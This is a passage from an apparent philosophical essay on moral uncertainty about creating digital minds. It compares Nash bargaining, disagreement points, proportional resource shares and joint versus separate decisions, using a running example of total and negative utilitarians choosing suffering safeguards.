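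If total and negative utilitarians controlled the resources together, the disagreement point, meaning what would happen without a deal, would be a question of fact, though perhaps a hard one. But one person's moral views don't literally negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the talk of bargaining is only a metaphor. In their approach, the task is to find some disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it as a free variable in that approach.

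That freedom is a serious weakness when people disagree about which answers are satisfactory. Someone who already thinks digital minds should exist with safeguards can choose the lottery or the frontier's worst values, someone who thinks none should exist can choose no creation, and each will find that bargaining supports her view.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the Nash product with adding up utilities, treats the choice of disagreement point as much less of a problem, arguing that assigning it a utility is much like assigning a utility to any other action. That is true for a given outcome, and in the running example everyone knows the value of every outcome on both views. The difficulty is deciding which outcome to use as the disagreement point, because different choices lead to no minds, all the minds with safeguards, or all the minds without them.

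If the disagreement point is "doing nothing", the outcome it represents depends on who is deciding. For a laboratory considering whether to build digital minds, it means creating none. For a government deciding whether to regulate an industry that is already building them, it means something close to full creation. The same person with the same credences would have to give the negative view a veto when running the laboratory and the total view a veto when working in government. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention using whichever option is best on non-moral grounds, but then which view needed the other's consent would depend on which plan was most profitable.

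Using the frontier's worst values as the disagreement point treats the views evenly and gives neither player a veto. But that point, (0, −0.01), combines the emptiness of no creation with the suffering of full creation, so it could not result from a failed negotiation. It also moves when the frontier does. Adding the option of more intense minds from the discussion of variance, worth 1 on the total view and −0.5 on the negative view, changes the worst values to 0 and −0.5. Full creation then wins above about one third, as it did when mass misery set the disagreement point.

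The lottery at least describes something that could happen, and it has a precedent in bargaining theory. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau 2008) analyzes a bargain between two people in which, if they fail to agree, one of them is picked at random with equal probability to choose the outcome within a reasonable restriction. Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a similar disagreement point from an analogy with markets. Each view's player owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view, and without a deal she spends it as she likes. If the options are indivisible, she holds a lottery ticket instead. In the running example, splitting the resources and holding the lottery have equal values, because half the minds are worth half as much.

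One of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases resembles the dispute about digital minds. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong even if they are happy. One charity would lead to two more births and another to two fewer. If two players, each representing one view, spend half the money on their favorite charities, the effects cancel out and neither player gains. Both players also value malaria nets, at 3 compared with 10 for their favorite charity. Giving everything to the nets yields gains of 3 and 3, and their product, 9, is higher than for any other way of spending the money.

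For a single undecided person, the lottery or the equivalent division is the best-justified of the candidate fallbacks, because it depends only on her credences and on what each view wants most. One defect is that if the exponents are also credences, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, the more credible view benefits twice, first from a better fallback and then from a larger exponent. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. It matters here, because with equal exponents safeguarded creation wins at credences from about 2% to 92%, and a person with 90% credence in the total view would build all the safeguards instead of a third of them.

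The lottery also rewards a view whose favorite option is terrible for the other side. Suppose the more intense minds are available again, and the total player now prefers them to full creation, though only by 0.01. At even credences, the negative player faces a 50% chance of half a unit of suffering if the talks fail, and to avoid it she will accept far more suffering than before. Full creation gives the total player a gain of 0.49 and the negative player a gain of 0.24, while safeguarded creation gives them 0.4499 and 0.2499. The product of the gains is larger for full creation, so it wins. The negative player therefore loses the safeguards because of an option that the total player hardly cares about and has not used as a threat. The lottery is also undefined when a view has several favorites. Strict negative utilitarianism would have at least two if engineers could make minds that never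 suffered, because it would rank creating only those minds equal to creating none.

Bargaining has an advantage over rescaling when the parties are real. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which considers agents in different universes who might cooperate without ever meeting, argues for a bargaining solution over variance normalization because normalization can leave an agent worse off than no compromise at all. In the running example, variance normalization recommends full creation at even credences when mass misery is among the options. Negative utilitarians who could otherwise have kept the world free of digital minds would lose by this compromise, so they would have no reason to join it. The argument has less force for one person with divided credences, since she has no state of "no compromise" to fall back on.

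### How an improbable view can still decide the matter

In Nash bargaining, a moral view can't gain influence by assigning larger values to outcomes, which is the usual route to fanaticism. A version of the total view with values a million times larger has no more influence than the ordinary version. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that an option must be acceptable to every player, so one improbable view can't impose its preferred option on the others.

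But requiring everyone's consent also produces the vetoes. If no digital minds are created when bargaining fails, a person who is 99.999% sure of the total view must leave the universe empty because of the remaining 0.001%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognize in general terms that an improbable view can win because the disagreement point is already so good for it that its player would refuse nearly everything the other side wants.

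An improbable view can also win without a veto. Suppose view 1 has high credence and prefers option A, while view 2 has low credence and prefers option B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule selects B outright if the ratio of view 2's credence to view 1's is greater than the product of two fractions:

- what view 1 loses if B replaces A, divided by what it still gains from B over the disagreement point;
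- what view 2 gains from B over the disagreement point, divided by what it gains from having B instead of A.

Let view 1 be the negative view and view 2 the total view, let A be no creation and B full creation, and let mass misery be the disagreement point. The first fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, because on the negative view full creation is 0.01 worse than no creation and 0.99 better than mass misery. The second is 1.99 ÷ 0.99. Their product is about 0.02, so Nash bargaining selects full creation if the credence in the total view is above roughly 2%. Someone with 97% credence in the negative view and 3% in the total view would therefore have to create as many of these minds as possible.

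This happens because the negative player has a weak bargaining position. Mass misery is a hundred times worse for her than full creation, so she will accept almost anything to avoid it. If the disagreement point is instead (0, −0.01), she gains nothing from full creation, so the first fraction is infinite and the rule never selects full creation. A person with 3% credence in the total view then creates 3% of the minds.

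To illustrate ordinary fanaticism, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She gives up nearly all her time and money to relieve suffering she doesn't believe exists, because she has read that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. They say it is unclear whether the Nash rule would require the same of her, partly because the answer depends on the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if the imagined negotiation fails. Large numbers of digital minds raise the same question. Bargaining makes claims about astronomical stakes harmless, but it gives the choice of disagreement point a great deal of influence.

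### Half the minds or the toss of a coin

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the Nash rule is equivalent to maximizing

*p* × log(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *p*) × log(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>).

Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing an expected value with each gain replaced by its logarithm, so each extra unit of gain on a view counts for less than the last. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. If one option has a value of 1.5 on each of two equally credible views and another has 2 on the first and 1 on the second, maximizing expected choiceworthiness ranks them equally. With a disagreement point of zero, their Nash products are 1.5 and 1.41, so Nash bargaining favors the first option.

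This explains why the rule favors compromise. Many people who can't decide between a charity for the poor and one for animals want to divide their money. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, expected choiceworthiness can't recommend dividing it unless the two charities tie. The Nash rule can recommend dividing it, and for the same reason it can recommend creating half the minds.

Its reason for doing so is odd, however. At even credences, with only full creation and no creation to choose from, each view values half the population as much as a coin toss between all the minds and none, so the Nash rule is indifferent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole of it. They conclude that expected choiceworthiness handles such cases better. Either the value of additional money or minds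 diminishes, in which case expected choiceworthiness can recommend splitting too, or splitting isn't really better than choosing an extreme.

One defense of tossing a coin is that if thousands of donors did it, about half the money would go to each charity, much as if each donor had split their donation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that a theory of moral uncertainty shouldn't have to depend on a coordination problem for its answer. More simply, the defense fails for digital minds because a decision about all the available resources might happen only once, and a single toss would create either all of the minds or none.

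The Nash rule is also cautious only about which view is right. For example, a project might have a one in 10,000 chance of producing mass misery and otherwise produce minds that never suffer. Its expected suffering would be 0.0001, the same as for safeguarded creation, and with a suitable amount of happiness each view would value the two projects equally. The Nash rule would then be indifferent between them. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would be too, but people don't generally recommend that rule as a way of playing safe.

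Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways of handling the lotteries that remain when no deal is possible. The person can carry out the lottery or, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, take the option most likely to win it. Their test case is a runaway trolley, with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of it and 90% in one that forbids this. One of the three finds a 10% chance of pushing him intuitively plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Under the second approach, she would not push him. But if the choice were between creating all the digital minds and creating none, the second approach would bring back the jump at 50% credence that proportional creation had avoided.

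### Other bargaining solutions

The best-known rival to Nash's rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of her largest possible gain. It replaces Nash's condition about removing unused options with one about improving the possibilities, so that a player who could hope for more gets more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave this solution aside.

In the running example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would change little at even credences. With the frontier's worst values as the disagreement point, safeguarded creation gives the total player 96% of her possible gain and the negative player 99%. The solution would equalize these shares at just over 96% by moving about 3% of the resources into minds without safeguards. If mass misery set the disagreement point, it would put two thirds of the resources into such minds, whereas Nash's rule would put all of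 them there. If failure meant no creation, the negative player would still veto everything. The standard version also gives the views equal weight, so someone with unequal credences would need a way to include those credences.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which rescales views by their spread over a set of options. They object that bargaining has an odd form of risk aversion and that its answers change when a person considers two decisions together instead of one at a time. The published paper is more favorable and leaves the question open. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote its conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior". In the draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider fanaticism the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining.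 For digital minds, the strength of that reason depends on the disagreement point, since a person who takes no creation or full creation as the default gives a veto to a view she may think almost certainly false.

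## Dividing resources between the views

In the bargaining models, all the moral views have to agree on one plan. Another approach is to divide the resources among the views and use each share as that view recommends. Someone with 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the negative view would let a total utilitarian decide how to use 60% of the available computers and energy, and a negative utilitarian decide how to use the rest. Some philanthropists already work roughly like this. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divides its credence among several "worldviews" and gives some money to each.

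### Shares that follow credence

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, calls his version internal bargaining. A person imagines that she is made up of sub-agents, each certain of one moral view, and gives each a share of her money and time in proportion to her credence in its view. If the sub-agents agree, they act together. If their aims don't affect each other, each spends its own share, so someone with 60% credence that reducing extinction risk comes first and 40% that reducing global poverty does would split her donations 60/40. If their aims conflict, they may trade, as the total utilitarian and anti-natalist players did when they agreed to give everything to malaria nets. Plant adds that a sub-agent with £1,000 might not bother to trade with one that has £1.

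Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* turns the idea into an economic model. It treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of the person's resources. Each owner can use its share in any way open to the person, and can trade or sign contracts with the others. On this model, the person should do whatever the owners would end up doing.

Lloyd's main case is a banker who plans to donate most of what she earns. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40% in one on which it is far better to help future generations by fighting climate change. The owners of the two shares have nothing to trade, so she gives 60% to health and 40% to the climate. If, on each theory, each percent of her donations does 5 units of good in the better cause and 1 unit in the other, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would have her give everything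 to health. Giving *h* percent to health has an expected choiceworthiness of 260 + 0.8*h*, which rises with *h*.

Nash bargaining with a lottery as the disagreement point also leads to a 60/40 division, provided neither theory is risk-averse. But if the health theory is risk-averse, its player will accept a worse deal to avoid the chance of getting nothing. In Lloyd's example, health's share falls to half. He sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money, and in his model it doesn't, because the owners start with definite shares. His model would therefore help a negative utilitarian who especially dreads the worst outcomes.

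When resources can't be divided, Lloyd allocates them between the views by lottery, with a separate lottery for each parcel if there are many. Suppose that digital minds could occupy 10,000 star systems and that someone has equal credence in the total and negative views. With a separate lottery for each system, there would be about a 95% chance that the total view would get between 49% and 51% of them. This avoids a single coin toss that would leave the universe either full or empty.

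### A ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom propose a division for a future with digital minds, although the parties in their example are humans and super-beneficiaries, the minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get all the resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

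On the total view, B is best, but C is about 99.99% as good because value is proportional to resources. From an ordinary human perspective, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be more than 90% as desirable because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, 0.01% of them is ten million, or about one for every 800 people now alive.

The 90% figure depends on how quickly human satisfaction levels off as wealth grows. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If all the resources came to 10<sup>30</sup> times today's wealth, policy A would give humans 30 such increases and policy C would give them 26, which is 87% as many. So the figure is about right if satisfaction grows this slowly, and too low if it levels off completely. Satisfaction from health, safety,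 company and a long life probably does level off. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's view that a morally uncertain person should set something aside for existing humans.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies and suggest some minimum shares for humans, with less confidence in the larger ones. Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Everybody should also get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of what humans get under policy C. Perhaps present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the resources, such as 10%. A total utilitarian would lose a thousand times as much from this as from policy C. Bostrom and Shulman also want society to put great weight on reducing suffering, but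 they don't set aside any resources for it.

### Why a share of her own doesn't satisfy a negative utilitarian

In the running example, someone with equal credence in the total and strict negative views would give each side half the resources. The total side fills its half with minds and builds no safeguards, while the negative side leaves its half empty. The result is worth 0.495 on the total view and −0.005 on the negative view.

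Humans who own 0.01% of the stars can live well whatever happens around the other stars. But a strict negative utilitarian cares just as much about suffering on computers owned by total utilitarians as on her own. Owning half the resources therefore lets her prevent only half the suffering she cares about.

Plant gives an example of the same difficulty. A diner is torn between a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and one on which it is permissible. She could order part of a meat dish and part of a salad, but Plant calls this a poor compromise because it is still much worse than a salad on the first view and barely better on the second.

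Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case in which dividing the resources is the worst option on both views. Ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One view favors using the bricks to save the canaries, and the other favors saving the giraffes. If half the bricks went to each mineshaft, the debris would make the flood deadlier and all the animals would die. Dividing resources might also be a mistake with safeguards for digital minds, if half a safeguard did no more good than none.

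Trade can solve these problems. In another of Lloyd's cases, two theories with equal credence each get 50 units of a resource. Under each theory, a unit spent on its preferred good is worth 10, a unit spent on the other theory's preferred good is worth −10, and a unit spent on a third good is worth 9. If each theory's share goes to its own preferred good, the total value under each theory is 500 − 500 = 0. If a contract commits all 100 units to the third good, the total is 900.

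Safeguarded creation is like the third good. The negative side can offer its half to the total side on condition that every mind in both halves has safeguards. The total side then gets almost twice the value it would if each side acted alone, and suffering falls by 98%.

The negative side could also drive a harder bargain. If it gave up just over 2% of the resources in return for safeguards on the total side's whole project, the total side would do as well as without a deal. The negative side would keep the other 48% empty, and suffering would be about half what it would be under safeguarded creation. Both sides would therefore accept a wide range of deals, and they need a rule to choose one.

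The Nash rule again selects safeguards on everything. Lloyd tentatively uses another rule, which he calls Position Maximin, because the Nash rule can't handle every theory. Each side ranks the deals on the Pareto frontier that leave neither side worse off than acting alone. The rule then compares each deal's lower position in the two rankings and picks the deal where that position is highest. A lexical negative utilitarian doesn't fit the Nash model but can take part here, since she would rank these deals in the same order as a strict negative utilitarian.

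At equal credences, Lloyd's rule gives almost the same answer as the Nash rule, with safeguards on about 99% of the resources. With 70% credence in the total view, Lloyd's rule leaves out safeguards on about 21% of the resources. This produces 23 times as much suffering as safeguarded creation and raises the total side's value by less than 1%, because the rule depends on how many deals a side prefers, not on how much better they are. The Nash rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use still selects safeguards on everything at 70%, so it is a better choice here for anyone whose moral views come with meaningful numbers.

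Even a small share of the resources lets the negative side secure a lot of safety, because safeguards reduce the total side's value by only about 4%. Each 1% of the resources that the negative side gives up can compensate the total side for safeguards on up to 25%. Someone with 96% credence in the total view could therefore have safeguards on nearly all the resources, and someone with 99% could have them on up to a quarter.

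### Levies, caps and empty regions

Shulman and Bostrom consider what a society would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. It might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. Total and negative utilitarians could use similar rules for digital minds. A levy would make the minds' creators pay for safeguards, and a cap would limit how much the minds could suffer. Shulman and Bostrom also think any policy with broad support should make it harder to produce misery very efficiently, even if humans have to give something up.

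The table compares some possible terms in the running example, again at equal credences.

| Terms | Total view | Negative view |
|---|---|---|
| Each side uses its own half, with no deal | 0.495 | −0.005 |
| The total side pays for safeguards in its half, and the other half stays empty | 0.475 | −0.00005 |
| The negative side pays for safeguards in the total side's half, and 47% stays empty | 0.500 | −0.00005 |
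| Minds with safeguards use all the resources | 0.950 | −0.0001 |
| Minds use all the resources, with suffering capped at 0.001 | 0.954 | −0.001 |
| Minds use all the resources, with suffering capped at 0.005 | 0.970 | −0.005 |

The total side would refuse a levy on its own half, because that would leave it worse off than no deal. Both sides would gain if the levy instead took about a twentieth of the negative side's half. Compared with this levy, safeguards on everything are far better for the total side and increase suffering by less than 0.00005. The product of the two sides' gains is about 90 times as large with the safeguards as with the levy.

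A suffering cap of 0.005 lets the total side take all the resources and gives the negative side nothing it wouldn't have had without a deal. The sensible level is about 0.0001, the amount of suffering that remains if all the minds have safeguards. Raising the cap tenfold to 0.001 increases value on the total view by only about 0.4%, while halving it to 0.00005 leaves almost half the resources unused.

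A cap on suffering gives the total side a reason to find safeguards that use fewer resources, since it keeps the resources it saves, while a fixed 5% levy gives it no such reason. But the two sides would disagree about whether the cap should rise as the population grows. If resources doubled, a fixed cap of 0.0001 would leave nearly all the new resources unused, so the total side would prefer to limit suffering per unit of happiness. That would let suffering grow without limit as long as happiness grew with it, and the negative side would have no reason to accept more suffering without getting something in return.

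Leaving regions empty is the least efficient of the three, because it reduces happiness and suffering in the same proportion. Without safeguards, the sides would have to leave 99% of the resources empty to get suffering as low as safeguarded creation does. Once safeguards are in place, also leaving a region empty helps very little, because so little suffering remains.

Giving each view its own region works between total utilitarians and people who care about particular places. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total views don't care where or when good things happen, so their influence might mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future. Someone who wants the Earth to stay much as it is could agree to that. But a negative utilitarian objects to suffering equally wherever it happens, so putting the minds in a faraway galaxy wouldn't answer her objection.

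### Which views can share cheaply

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes bounded from unbounded views in asking how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future. On a bounded view, value has a limit, so beyond some point extra resources add almost nothing. On an unbounded view, value can always increase, and on the total view it doubles when resources double. The series calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. By that standard, policy C is near-best for a total utilitarian and perhaps for an ordinary human too. A total utilitarian who gets half the resources and makes no deal has only 50% of the value she could have had.

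Resources can usually be divided between a bounded view and an unbounded one with little loss on either view, as long as the bounded view values only what happens in its own share. A small share is enough to satisfy the bounded view, and the remainder is worth almost as much as the whole on the unbounded view.

Compromise is harder between two unbounded views. Suppose one person wants as much pleasure as possible, another wants as many satisfied preferences as possible, and each thinks that the minds the other would build are worthless. An even division gives each of them half of what they want. They can do better only if they find a kind of mind that both value. If it produced 90% as much pleasure as the first person's favorite design and 90% as many satisfied preferences as the second's, they should spend all the resources on minds of that kind.

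On the strict negative view, no outcome is better than one with zero suffering. But a negative utilitarian can't secure that outcome by controlling only her own portion of the resources, because she also objects to suffering in the total utilitarian's portion. How much the total side gives up in a compromise therefore depends on the share of resources that safeguards take up. If they took up 60% instead of 5%, the total side would do better with no deal than with safeguards on everything, and the two sides would have to settle for safeguards on part of the resources.

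A total utilitarian would be easier to bargain with if her values had an upper limit. If she could get 90% of the greatest possible value from a tenth of the resources, she might agree to create minds with safeguards on that tenth and leave the rest empty. There would then be a tenth as much suffering as if all the resources were used to create minds with safeguards. But an upper limit is as hard to accept here as it was when offered as a cure for fanaticism.

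A weak negative utilitarian counts happiness as well as suffering, so her view is unbounded in both directions, but she may have little need for a deal. MacAskill mentions draft work in which he estimates that, given moral uncertainty, suffering and other bads should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. At those weights, she would want the minds in the running example to be created, with or without safeguards.

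### Objections to proportional shares

Dividing things in proportion may just be a habit. Lloyd cites research on savers, who tend to divide their money equally among the funds on offer. They often put four fifths into bonds if a provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks if the numbers are reversed. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection better than any similar intuition about investments, which won't convince anyone who doesn't share the intuition. A better reply is that the savers' mistake depends on the number of funds. Splitting the negative view into three versions doesn't increase its total share, because the versions divide the same credence.

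Critics can also object that we don't divide resources in proportion to our credences when we face ordinary risk. Someone who is 60% sure of rain just takes an umbrella. Lloyd replies that moral uncertainty is different. If someone bets on many rolls of a die, her luck evens out, so maximizing expected value will almost certainly pay off in the end. But if the total view is false, it is false in every galaxy, so the errors don't even out across galaxies. This removes one argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness, although many people would also maximize expected value in a gamble they could take only once.

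Plant tries to show the difference with two choices. In both, you can save one life for certain. In the first, the alternative is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, it is to convert somebody to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, in which case the conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. Plant thinks that the gamble is reasonable in the first case and a mistake in the second, because a billion saved lives would certainly have value. Creating happy digital minds is more like the second case, since we could be sure that they were happy and still doubt that their existence added any value. But the chance of achieving something worth a billion lives is the same in both cases, so a defender of expected choiceworthiness can say that Plant's intuition is wrong.

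Proportional shares also ignore how much more is at stake on one view than on another. If someone moves her credence from the negative view to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times more, the shares don't change. Lloyd defends this by denying that we can compare amounts of value across theories, partly because any fixed exchange rate between the total and average views gives implausible results in some cases.

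A common unit is harder to deny for total and strict negative utilitarians, because both count suffering. Lloyd discusses a similar case, two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. MacAskill and colleagues think that these two theories obviously agree about the value of saving a human. Lloyd disagrees, because one could say that humans matter more on the theory that counts only humans. Similarly, one could say that suffering matters more on the negative view, which counts only suffering. This shows that we don't have to accept a common unit, but it doesn't show that there is none.

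If the two views do share a unit, full creation has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.49 at equal credences. Dividing the resources without a deal has 0.245, half as much. A deal that puts safeguards on everything has about 0.475, only 3% less than full creation. So someone who isn't sure whether the views share a unit can accept the deal at little risk.

Another worry, raised by Plant, is that bargaining might not explain why learning about morality is worthwhile, because a side that expects to lose credence if the person studies more philosophy would oppose the study. But somebody who can predict that her credence in a view will fall should already have lowered it. Lloyd suggests that each side expects an infallible adviser to agree with it, since each is certain that its own theory is true. In the running example, the total side would expect to get all the resources after the advice, and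 would give up at most about 4% of the value it gets from safeguarded creation in exchange for the advice. The negative side would expect an empty universe, and would also want the advice. This is the right result, but the reason for it is strange, because one of the two sides must be wrong about what the adviser will say.

The hardest question for the property rights approach is what owners may do to each other. Lloyd compares moral views to a person who knows an embarrassing secret about someone else and can charge for silence only if the law allows gossip. In his model, owners may use their resources in any way open to the decision maker, so the total side may create minds that suffer, and the negative side has to pay for safeguards. Under a rule against causing suffering without the other side's consent, the total side would have to pay instead. A strict negative utilitarian might want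 nothing the total side could offer except relief of suffering elsewhere, so she would again have a veto.

Without such a rule, even the worst views get resources to use freely. Suppose someone is 99.999% sure of the total view and 0.001% sure of the Reverse Total View, on which happiness is bad and suffering is good. Expected choiceworthiness would give the Reverse Total View no practical influence. But in Lloyd's model, its owner would control 0.001% of the resources and use them to create misery. In a future that could hold 10<sup>45</sup> digital lives, that would be 10<sup>40</sup> lives of agony. The total side couldn't offer this owner a trade, since anything better on one of the two views is worse on the other by the same amount. The person could avoid the problem by giving the Reverse Total View no credence, or by forbidding owners to do anything the other side finds abhorrent. But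 a strict negative utilitarian would want to use the same prohibition against full creation, and the idea of proportional shares gives no reason why she shouldn't.

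## Whether the result depends on how decisions are grouped and timed

The examples so far have treated the creation of digital minds as a single choice. A real person or laboratory would make many choices over many years, and would learn new facts and hear new arguments along the way. With several of the methods, the answer then depends on which choices they consider together and when they make them.

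### One decision or two

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the total view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction risk matters much more than homelessness. On the common-sense view, killing is much worse than letting die, and the homeless have a slightly better claim to the money. Each cell below lists the value on the total view first, then the value on the common-sense view.

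| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash bargaining to each decision separately, with the worst available values as the disagreement point, she has to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average value is zero on both views. She has a one in four chance of killing somebody and giving the money to the homeless, which both views consider far worse than letting two die and funding extinction risk. If she bargains over both decisions at once, she lets two die and funds extinction risk, which gives each view 9 out of a possible 10.

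Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate decisions a "small-world" model and the combined one a "grand-world" model. Variance normalization over the available options has the same defect. Each of Jenny's decisions is a tie when taken separately. When they are combined, the four options have the same spread on both views, so she can add the two numbers in each cell, and letting two die while funding work to reduce extinction risk has the highest total, 18.

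Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale gives the same answer whether decisions are made together or one at a time, provided that every view treats the issues as separate. In the table, letting two die is worse by 1 on the total view and better by 19 on the other, while funding extinction risk reduction is better by 19 on the total view and worse by 1 on the other. Jenny therefore reaches the good compromise even if she never considers the two decisions together.

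### The number of minds and the budget for safeguards

The same thing can happen with digital minds. Suppose someone with equal credence in the total and strict negative views decides in one meeting how many minds to create, and in another whether to set aside 5% of the resources to prevent suffering in them. She uses the Nash rule both times, again with the worst available values as the disagreement point. In the first meeting she decides to spend half the resources on creating minds, and in the second to install safeguards for half of those minds.

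| How she decides | Share of resources used for minds | Share of minds with safeguards | Total view | Negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two meetings | 50% | 50% | 0.485 | −0.0025 |
| In one meeting | 100% | 100% | 0.950 | −0.0001 |

Deciding on numbers and safeguards in one meeting, rather than separately, is nearly twice as good on the total view and leaves about a twenty-fifth of the suffering. In separate meetings, neither side has anything to offer the other. In a joint meeting, the total side can accept safeguards, losing only about 4% of what it wants, and the negative side can accept more minds, because it has little objection to minds with safeguards. Bostrom proposed a moral parliament with this kind of exchange between issues in mind.

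The gap is wider at 70% credence in the total view. Separate decisions then create 70% of the possible population, with safeguards for only 30% of it, and cause about fifty times as much suffering as a joint decision. Under methods that let the larger side win any choice between two options, she would create all the minds and protect none of them.

Bargaining over decisions jointly does better on both views here, but it is hard to say where to stop adding decisions. Suppose that she also controls a fund that could either relieve 0.5 units of existing suffering or create 0.51 units of happiness in minds that never suffer. If she bargains over the fund alone, she splits it evenly between the two uses, which together with safeguarded creation gives 1.45 on the total view and 0.25 on the negative view. If she bargains over everything at once, with the frontier's worst values as the disagreement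 point, she spends the whole fund on relief and creates all the minds without safeguards, which gives 1.49 and 0.49.

The second result is better on both views, so the wider bargain isn't a mistake. The relief gives the negative side so much that safeguards would raise its gain by only another 2%, while lowering the total side's by 4%. But then she can't know whether to protect digital minds until she has listed everything else her moral views disagree about. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the right grand-world model is the largest one, which nobody could ever use.

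### Bargains made before the size of the universe is known

Bargainers can also bet on facts. A total utilitarian cares much more about having influence if the reachable universe is large than if it is small, so she might give up her influence in the small case in return for more in the large one.

Suppose someone has 90% credence in the total view and 10% in the strict negative view, and must decide how to spend a fund. The fund could relieve one unit of existing suffering, whatever the size of the universe, or pay for digital minds that never suffer. Those minds would produce 2 units of happiness if the reachable universe is small and 2,000 if it is large, and both sizes are equally likely. If there is no deal between the two views, the fund is divided between them in proportion to their credences.

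| | Spent on relief if small | Spent on relief if large | Expected value, total view | Expected value, negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10% | 10% | 901 | 0.1 |
| Nash bargain | 100% | 0% | 1,000.5 | 0.5 |

The total side gives up its whole share in the small universe and gets the negative side's share in the large one. Both sides expect to do better, and the Nash rule selects this deal whether or not it uses credences as exponents.

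Then astronomers discover that the universe is small. She is still 90% sure of the total view, but the deal commits her to spending the entire fund on relief. On the total view this is worth 1, compared with 1.9 without the deal. She has learned nothing that counts against the total view, which has lost its influence because its delegates lost a bet.

The writer Wei Dai described this puzzle in 2014. In comments on the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo 2019), he called it "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" and said that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper didn't seem to address it. Another participant suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, which is the rate at which they value future benefits less than present ones. That wouldn't help here, because neither side discounts the future. The two sides bet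 because one has more to gain in a large universe and the other doesn't.

For the same reason, the puzzle affects only part of the dispute over digital minds. If a fixed share of the minds' experience is suffering, the stakes grow with the size of the universe on both views, so the total side can't gain influence in the large universe by giving up little in return. The bet is attractive only when the negative side is mainly concerned with something that stays the same size, such as the suffering that already exists.

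Wei Dai adds that a version of the puzzle arises for maximizing expected choiceworthiness if the exchange rate between views is calculated from the options, as it is in variance normalization. Before the decision maker knows the size of the universe, the expected difference between spending everything on minds and spending everything on relief is 1,000 on the total view and 1 on the negative view. Equalizing the variance therefore makes one unit on the negative view count as much as 1,000 on the total view. If she keeps this rate after learning that the universe is small, she should choose relief unless she is more than 99.9% sure of the total view. If she calculates the rate only after learning the size, she should choose minds if she is more than 50% sure of the total view. At 90% credence, she therefore funds relief in the first case and minds in the second.

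This doesn't happen if she sets the rate another way, for example by assuming that both views agree about how bad suffering is. She then funds the minds in both universes at 90% credence, and learning the size doesn't change her decision.

### A sequence that every view ranks lower

In the fund example, each side knowingly took a risk. Gustafsson shows that a person can also end up with an outcome that is worse according to every view she takes seriously, just by following a method correctly at each step.

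Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 60%. If the argument favors the first theory, she will choose between an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and an option worth 4 on both. If it favors the second theory, she will face the same choice with the 5 and the 1 swapped. If she follows the more credible theory in either case, she will choose the option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other.

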